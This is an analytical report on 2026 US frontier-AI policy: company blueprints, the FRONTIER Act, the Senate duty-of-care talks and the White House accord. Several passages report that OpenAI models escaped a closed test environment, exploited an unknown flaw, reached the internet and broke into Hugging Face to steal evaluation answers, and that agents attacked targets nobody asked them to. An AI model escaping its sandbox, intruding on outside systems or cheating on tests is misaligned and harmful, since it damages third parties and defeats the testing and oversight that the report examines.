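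The blueprint's partial reply is that several sources of expertise are better than a "single institutional gatekeeper". CAISI's recent history supports this, because officials had told it in June to stop publishing its evaluations, and a private assessor with a legal right to publish would be harder to silence. But an administration that controlled CAISI could also control which assessors it certified, so private assessors would be only partly independent of politics.

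There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop one with AI developers, using their data. Khan warned that whoever shapes the benchmark largely decides what the law requires. She proposed letting companies contribute, but publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them and giving CAISI the final say.

### Reverse federalism

OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism". States pass similar laws, Congress adopts what they have in common, and the federal law then replaces them. The templates are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists the elements that OpenAI wanted other states to copy: published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and independent audits. If enough states copied them, developers would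 have something close to a national standard even without Congress.

OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and, in 2025, had offered voluntary federal testing in return for relief from state rules. It now accepted binding duties at both the federal and state levels, which was a considerable change. But Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should not carry out highly technical reviews or manage major national-security risks, so a state that wanted to test models itself would be departing from the plan. The three state laws offer much more support for OpenAI's proposals on disclosure and audits than for its proposed CAISI test, which none of them includes.

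A federal law can override state laws on the day it takes effect, but Khan thought CAISI would need years to develop its methods and certify assessors. During that time, California could no longer enforce SB 53, and the federal replacement would not yet work. OpenAI wrote that preemption should come with the federal framework "in place", which could mean when Congress passes the law or when CAISI starts testing. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI completes its first required evaluations.

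### Anthropic's power to block, and the other developers

Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for dangers from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and for automated research that could make those dangers worse. They would publish a report on the remaining risk every six months. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company, examine its most capable models and publish any disagreement.

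Anthropic thought the government should ultimately have some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, and offered several options. An agency might fine a developer, bar it from releasing further models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first. Congress could also limit the agency to acting on specified grounds, such as a missing evaluation or a finding by the developer or the evaluator that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

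Restricting the agency in this way would protect companies from officials who disliked them, which Anthropic had reason to want in June 2026. It would also leave the agency unable to act if the evaluator missed or played down a danger, so the choice of evaluator would matter a great deal. Anthropic suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

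The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals are each stricter in a different way, and Congress could combine them. OpenAI's would have officials examine each covered model before release but give them no power to stop the release. Anthropic's could let officials stop a model, but it does not tie the outside evaluation to each release, so a model might already be on sale when the evaluator examined it.

Anthropic was much more demanding on state law, opposing preemption unless the federal regime at least matched the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, it wanted federal law to replace state law only on the functions Congress had taken over, and it did not want compliance with federal law to shield a company from state lawsuits.

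The positions of Google, Microsoft and Meta are less clear. In a passage about international standards, Lehane praised a July paper by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. All three companies signed that summer's letter on open weights, which took no position on mandatory testing.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of a bill they had not formally introduced. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish safety plans, report serious incidents and hire private auditors licensed by CAISI. Developers would not have to submit models to the government before release. The draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its existing budget. For three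 years, states could not enforce laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, though they could still regulate how the models are used.

Industry's response was mostly favourable. Lehane called the draft a productive step with many provisions worth supporting. NetChoice applauded the national standard but objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" and to data-sharing duties that could expose trade secrets. The draft directed CAISI to write the rules and license the auditors, which addressed much of NetChoice's earlier complaint about missing audit standards. It also divided authority between Congress and the states much as a16z had proposed in December 2025, though this similarity does not show that a16z endorsed the draft.

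Other critics thought the testing provisions were too weak. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen said in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that the provisions were "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Bullock, the legal scholar who had criticised the ban on Fable 5, pointed out that a developer could hire an auditor, open its files and then perhaps ignore the advice. He still preferred these audits to those in Illinois, where auditors would compete for the developers' business and so have a reason to be lenient. Federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest could counter that.

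The larger dispute was over preempting state law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" in his statement to Roll Call, and his group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose it. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and supported the licensed auditors, but opposed the limits on states. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety, but thought enacting it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much.

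Unions objected even more strongly. In AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, the leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave the draft a "hard no", calling it a giveaway to the industry that would block responsible state laws. Their statement does not discuss the audits. Representative Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, described "intense" pushback from civil-rights, labour and safety groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union, according to Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026). In Massachusetts, Common Cause and the Disability Law Center were among the groups that asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas conservative, also objected, calling federal preemption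 a "non-starter".

The fullest argument against preemption came in a letter of 18 June with more than 100 signatories, including AI Now, UnidosUS, Public Citizen, the Service Employees International Union and the Alliance for Secure AI. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the draft's audit rules as "legitimate proposals" that Congress could pass separately. It argues that rules on using a model cannot be separated from rules on developing it. For example, if a state forbids chatbots to explain how to build a bioweapon, a company has to comply mainly by training its model differently, so a court could treat the rule as regulating development.

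Bullock found support for this in a Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk. The court struck down the ban because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which federal law barred states from doing. Judges might reason the same way about chatbots, although the draft's wording was new and no court had interpreted it.

One of the letter's examples, algorithms that deny loans because of race, is less convincing. The draft left generally applicable laws in force, which should include most laws against lending discrimination. But a state rule written specifically for AI lending models would have been at greater risk.

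Bullock thought most safety advocates would have supported the draft or stayed neutral if it had clearly replaced only state laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Unions and civil-rights groups might still have objected, because they also saw the bill as a favour to the industry.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the sponsors introduced a much narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations to publish a report with each release and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also publish a safety plan and undergo yearly audits. The largest, roughly five companies, would hire a licensed verifier to assess their precautions continuously, including for models used only internally. The commerce secretary could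 suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would replace state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for these risks, but not state rules on AI development generally.

The emergency power went further than OpenAI's blueprint, but it also offered developers some protection, because federal officials would have no other way to restrict a frontier model over catastrophic risk. That might have protected Anthropic from an order as sudden as the one on Fable 5. A suspension would last 45 days at first and 90 days once final, and the government would have to prove its case at a hearing.

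The bill also gave verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy.

The standard that verifiers would apply is more questionable. A developer's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a $100 billion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model would be acceptable if its expected benefits were $2 billion. The standard has no upper limit on risk, so a more useful model could be allowed a larger risk, even if the people in danger received none of the benefits. Verifiers would also have to estimate the benefits and the risk with very little evidence.

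The bill is clearer about public information, and it adopts part of the open-source developers' argument about marginal risk. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in a similar form elsewhere. But the other source cannot be another foundation model, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too.

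Several critics of the June draft welcomed the changes. *What They're Saying*, a press release from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bill, quotes Bullock calling the new text "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Nathan Calvin of Encode called it meaningfully better than the draft, though he and Bullock both wanted further changes. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised it for concentrating on a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. Sponsors choose friendly comments for their press releases, and this one quotes no union, civil-rights group, trade association or frontier developer. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September.

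The remaining objections concerned both the federal requirements and the limits on state law. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, wanted some of the audit provisions clarified and asked Congress not to displace state laws until the federal replacements were ready. Khan had raised the same concern about OpenAI's plan. The July text had no clause tying preemption to the federal rules, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws could remain preempted with nothing in their place. The bill also dropped the draft's whistleblower protections and contained no money for the new Commerce Department official who would run the scheme.

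### "Pacing the Frontier"

Two days before the sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the bill, cited the escape as the kind of incident that companies should not keep secret.

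A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading laboratories published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison counted 1,324 signatures. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists among the signatories Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wanted to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing progress together.

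In the statement, the signatories did not ask for a pause, a licence or a compulsory test, or commit their employers to anything. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, nevertheless cited it when he called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" in his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). Altman was moving toward a similar position, telling a podcast that the world might have to slow AI development to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

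Pacing would depend on testing, though the statement does not mention testing. Laboratories that agreed to slow down together would need someone to measure progress inside each one and check that none was cheating. Testing models only before public release would not be enough. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never intended to release, so the mandatory evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint would not have covered it. The periodic private assessments might have covered it if one had taken place before the break-in.

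## September 2026: laboratory heads ask for rules and the Senate talks fail

On 12 September 2026, the leaders of four AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development. OpenAI and Anthropic were already asking Congress for mandatory testing. Less than three weeks later, the Senate's main attempt to write a frontier AI law had stalled.

Supporters of a law cited mostly the same events. Over the summer, models from several companies had broken into outside computer systems during tests, or tried to. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In September, several current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned about their companies' work. One of them, Jacob Coxon, had worked at both and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation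 into OpenAI.

### OpenAI's statement of 9 September

Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" regulation, meaning requirements that depend on what a model can do. These requirements were common rules for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules for reporting incidents, better national preparedness, and shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement. Most of them came from OpenAI's June blueprint.

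He also wanted to require developers to monitor their models for misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal in unintended ways, and to show that their safeguards work. If a model got past another organisation's security during development or testing and either did material damage or took confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. This rule would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

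Lehane's conditions were that federal rules cover only the handful of laboratories at the frontier and do not indirectly restrict open weights. Unlike the blueprint, the statement did not call for Congress to override state laws. In it, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including one to approve independent assessors and one to register AI auditors. OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them, and Lehane said the recent jump in capabilities had changed the company's view.

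The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* wrongly listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among OpenAI's demands. Lehane mentioned such a gate only as something OpenAI had introduced for its own Astra model, which had to pass an alignment evaluation before more of the company's staff could use it. He did not ask Congress to require one, and OpenAI's gate controlled internal use, not public release. The difference matters because a legal gate, unlike OpenAI's blueprint, would keep a model off the market until someone had evaluated it.

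The Next Web also revived the argument about compliance costs, noting that large laboratories already do everything on OpenAI's list. Lehane's exemption would spare startups, and OpenAI's existing practices are weak evidence against a rule even for a company just reaching the frontier. If the tests are useful, a law that makes a less careful competitor run them serves its purpose.

### Four laboratory heads on one day

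On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

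Pacing meant that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. Amodei thought the pause that others proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, so an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk.

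He proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, including offices, badges and laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and called on governments to require it of the others. Such evaluators could have seen the research prototype that helped attack Hugging Face, but the essay's outline of the plan gives them no power to stop a model.

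Amodei's second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, because competitors that agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought the most feasible agreement was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder to get, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI harder still.

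Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, made the day's clearest request for a federal law. She wanted Congress to require tests of frontier models and let the government block the most advanced ones if they proved unsafe, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. She also wanted an end to sales of the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries.

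The other three leaders responded within nine hours, according to a second article by Berkowitz (2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

| Leader | On slowing down | What he asked of the government |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow the rate at which models improve | Require outside evaluators in every frontier company, help companies coordinate, and negotiate with other countries |
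| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" | Welcomed a "federal framework", but said OpenAI did not have to wait for a law |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | "Dario is right" | Made no specific request in his post |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct and said the details needed work | Made no specific request in his post |

The agreement was real but limited. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators and told employees that the company was considering slower development, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Musk and Hassabis endorsed an essay in a sentence or two, which is little evidence of whether their companies would support a testing law. Musk also had a business interest in good relations with Anthropic, a major customer of his data centres.

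Amodei partly acknowledged a difficulty with his plan. He wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led China's, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. In the spring, CAISI had put DeepSeek about eight months behind. If that was still roughly the lead, American companies could not slow down by the year or two he wanted unless China also slowed down or the United States lengthened its lead. This helps explain why Heck asked for chip controls in the same post as a testing law. The difficulty is not an objection to testing itself, since a test that takes a few weeks uses only a small part of an eight-month lead.

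### Doubts about the companies' motives

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, repeated his argument that a slowdown would let China catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season trick.

A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to follow it alone, because it would lose customers to competitors that carried on as before. That excuse is weaker for OpenAI, because Altman had said the company could act without a law or an antitrust exemption, and it had already said in August that it would slow work on Astra because of the model's hacking skills. It is therefore reasonable to judge OpenAI partly by what it did next.

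The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source and concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". None of the three steps mentions open models, but the suspicion had some basis, because a limit on the rate of progress would also bind a company that wanted to publish a frontier model's weights, and Anthropic had not signed the summer's open-weights letter.

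Trump's objection was almost the opposite of the claim that regulation would enrich the leading laboratories. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that he called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax and wrote that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it. Which claim is closer to the truth depends on what the rule requires, and on 12 September there was no agreed rule.

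### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

On 15 September, at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington, Lehane endorsed part of the FRONTIER Act, the House bill under which licensed outsiders would examine the largest developers' precautions. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had supported a federal mandate for third-party assessment. OpenAI had already proposed private assessors and yearly audits in June. The new step was supporting a provision in a bill, which commits a company to more than a blueprint does because Congress can vote on it.

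The endorsement covered only parts of the bill, so it does not show that OpenAI accepted the commerce secretary's emergency power to suspend a model.

OpenAI's position was now quite different from that of NetChoice, which had objected to the audits in the June draft. Some House members thought smaller companies needed more of a voice. Representatives Russell Fry, a South Carolina Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, were forming a caucus on AI small businesses that would start work on its own federal framework.

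### The Senate's duty of care

The Senate talks had begun before Amodei's essay. On 10 September Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text, so outsiders learned about the talks mostly from Senate aides and a lobbyist who was involved.

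Rozen (2026) described the terms under consideration in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

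The bill was stricter on paper than OpenAI's blueprint, which gave officials no power to block anything. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was nonetheless the most supportive of the talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the bill would let the industry police itself.

The worry makes sense if the developer supplies the proof. Suppose a model can break into a hospital network when its safeguards are off, but its developer tests it only with them on, finds nothing alarming and sends those results to the commerce secretary. Officials would have the power to block the model but no reason to use it. If government scientists test the model themselves, they can switch the safeguards off and find the problem.

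The main dispute was therefore over who would run the tests. Klobuchar said an agreement should require developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. She had raised her concerns publicly on 9 September, as Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Cruz described the aim as legislation on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". A bill that followed his description closely might not have covered the hospital model, even though the summer's incidents all involved hacking.

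Some of OpenAI's reasons have to be inferred. Lehane had written on 9 September that Congress should act before it adjourned and should not "let the perfect become the enemy of the good", and these talks looked like the best chance of a law that year. The bill would also have replaced state laws on the same risks, as OpenAI had requested in June. A duty of care lets a company choose its own precautions, which suits a developer that trusts its methods or would rather not have officials choose for it.

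OpenAI and Anthropic had both changed their positions since the 2024 fight over SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed that bill, which rested on a duty of "reasonable care", while Anthropic had wanted something close to what the senators were now discussing. By 2026 Anthropic was asking for more. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had compared political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a whole day to say hello. That slowness was a reason not to accept just any bill, because a weak law that displaced state rules could be slow to replace.

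The negotiators had also not settled how strong the power to block a model would be, which would depend largely on whether the model stayed off the market while a court considered the company's challenge. If it stayed off, an official's mistake could cost the developer months of sales, but otherwise a dangerous model might be in wide use before the judge ruled.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

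Twenty organisations wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, with three demands that they called a minimum. ARI (2026) published the letter.

The government, rather than the companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards. Independent auditors should have to examine advanced models, including before a company uses them internally. Federal rules should be a floor, so that Congress does not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

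The Senate's duty of care, as reported, fell short of all three. The FRONTIER Act came closer on audits, but it set no binding federal safety standards and would replace some state rules. The letter did not ask for a licence or explicitly say that officials should be able to block a release, so it was less specific on that point than Heck had been four days earlier. It also did not explain how an office as small as CAISI would write good standards.

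Safety groups such as Encode, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund signed. So did the consumer groups Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge, the democracy groups Common Cause and Issue One, and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, who had lost his primary in June, was one of five people who signed as individuals.

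Consumer Reports was one of the groups whose position had shifted. In March 2024 it had signed the civil-rights groups' letter that called the evidence for existential risk largely speculative. It now signed a statement saying that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks".

The large civil-rights organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the NAACP, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, did not sign the letter. They did not necessarily oppose its demands. The ACLU had objected to the June draft's limits on state law, so it probably agreed with at least the third demand. But the letter never mentions discrimination, so it offered little to groups that had spent three years asking for tests of hiring and lending software.

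### How the talks stalled

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal instead wanted a vote on their own testing bill, which had been pending in Cruz's committee for a year. In a letter to congressional leaders they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", which was also the objection to the Senate talks. Their bill would have made the federal government responsible for testing, but it did not include the blocking power that the negotiators were discussing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran were promoting a third idea, a law requiring a "kill switch" that would let a person shut down an AI system.

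On 16 September, Representatives Lori Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation and indicated that the House would not act before a six-week recess. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, pointed out that Congress had not even passed a budget and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

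The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz and Klobuchar both said the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said the two parties still had not agreed on the bill, so the committee could take it up only in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He had cancelled one committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

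The three negotiators probably failed to produce a text because they disagreed over how far the bill should go and, above all, over who would test the models. A law would have been unlikely even if they had agreed, since the House was about to leave and Trump had just dismissed the danger as a hoax, but they could have written a text without the House or the president. On 7 October Cantwell published her own framework, which included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

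## From the September accord to December 2026: voluntary testing and three stronger bills

On 29 September 2026, with the Senate talks stalled, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord on safety controls. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump still opposed legislation when he signed it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By early December, the administration had added deadlines, and members of Congress had drafted three bills that would let the government block a dangerous model.

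### What the companies promised

According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed.

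The accord was Zuckerberg's idea, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor and Politico. He had talked to House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before, then circulated a draft while Huang gathered support. Meta's position on mandatory testing had been unclear all summer. A company that wanted to avoid a testing law would have had good reason to write a voluntary alternative, but Meta declined to comment on its role, and Zuckerberg publicly called the accord "a start".

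A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, sets out the four commitments. Each company would monitor what its models can do and how they behave in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors would receive their reports.

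The monitoring covers training as well as use, so it could catch a research prototype like the one that helped break into Hugging Face. But the auditor examines the company's controls, not the model. If a company's monitoring found that a new model could break into a hospital network, the auditor would confirm that the monitoring worked, the directors would read the reports, and the company could still release the model. In July 2023 several of the same companies promised the Biden White House outside testing before release, so on this point the new accord commits them to less.

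Companies face no consequences for declining to sign, and Duball found no announced means of enforcing the promises of those that signed. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord depends on outside auditors, but he said outsiders would struggle to examine such complex models. He also said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could catch people who misused them, which is close to Andreessen's case for punishing misuse instead of regulating development.

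Not all signatories saw the accord as a substitute for a law. It says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Amodei told reporters that the way to address AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion, so his signature is little evidence that Anthropic had dropped its request for mandatory tests. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

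Also on 29 September, Senator Ted Cruz blocked a Democratic bill that would have given federal reviewers access to models 45 days before release. Trump's June order allows up to 30 days, and only if the developer agrees. The longer period would cause little delay if reviewers worked while the developer finished its own tests. Cruz had attacked prior approval in 2025. Roll Call reported on 7 October that he had recently said he wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety and that a federal standard would have to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws". This suggests he might accept outside assessment in exchange for limits on the states, but would be harder to persuade to accept review by federal officials.

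### The task force and its deadlines

Trump had suggested a board of about ten people to oversee the companies. On 4 October he announced a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, among the task force's members. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations.

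On 3 December the task force met the six companies and set dates. By 31 December each company will form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

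The order of these dates is awkward because the auditors start as much as a month before a company must have standards for them to audit against, and the directors may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The six companies had 28 days to find an auditor. NetChoice had complained that the 19 months Illinois allowed was too short. Large companies can hire someone in 28 days, but the White House has announced no test of whether the auditor is competent or independent. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, although Anthropic had suggested in June that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

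Ferguson's place on the task force may make the promises slightly easier to enforce. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, so a company that advertised an audit it had never commissioned would risk FTC action. But this power would not cover an unsafe release that the company had described honestly. Trump had left the FTC off his list of the agencies that would deal with misuse.

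### CAISSI and the White House

While the task force organised private audits, the government's own testers at CAISSI were reporting informally to a White House office by early November, and three senior officials might soon move there, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

No statute guarantees CAISSI's independence. Its staff work for a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss, so their freedom to publish an unwelcome result has always depended on custom. Informal reporting weakens that custom in a way that is hard for outsiders to see. If a test showed that a favoured company's model was dangerous, the White House could learn of it before anyone else and decide who else should know.

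The arrangement has some merit, because a warning about a model's hacking skills is more useful if it reaches people who can order agencies to repair their systems. But testers can warn the White House without working under it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. The same argument applies to the government's tests of AI, which outsiders cannot verify while CAISSI does not publish them.

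### Whether a release needs approval

Hashim and colleagues write that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise what the administration already does. The official documents do not support a literal reading of this claim. The June order, by its own terms, authorises no mandatory licence or preclearance. The accord is voluntary, and the December deadlines concern teams, auditors and standards, not approval before release.

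The framework for reviewing models would settle the matter, but officials did not publish it after finishing it in August. Semafor reported that month that the framework would probably resemble the voluntary evaluations already under way. It also noted that if the text stayed secret, companies that officials had not briefed would find it hard to decide whether to take part. This would mainly disadvantage smaller developers.

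Officials' actions are better evidence for Hashim and colleagues' view than anything officials have published. In the spring they objected to wider access to Claude Mythos, and in June they used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The Mythos case is less clear than it first looked, because Anthropic said on 2 June that it had added another 150 organisations, according to Fortune (2026). Either the White House dropped its objection or the objection only delayed the expansion.

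Developers therefore do not legally need approval before a launch, but they have strong reasons to find out what officials think first. This arrangement is looser than licensing but gives companies less certainty.

People describe the arrangement according to what they want next. Trump calls it "self-policing". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google called the June order an important step, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should continue to develop through "democratic institutions", which is compatible with wanting a statute. In May, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute saw the plans for the order as a recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). That reading is hard to reconcile with the September accord, which relies on the companies to regulate themselves.

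### Cantwell's framework

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her alternative on 7 October. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill under which NIST's AI centre would write voluntary testing standards. Her new proposal would require NIST to write enforceable standards and would bar the sale of any covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

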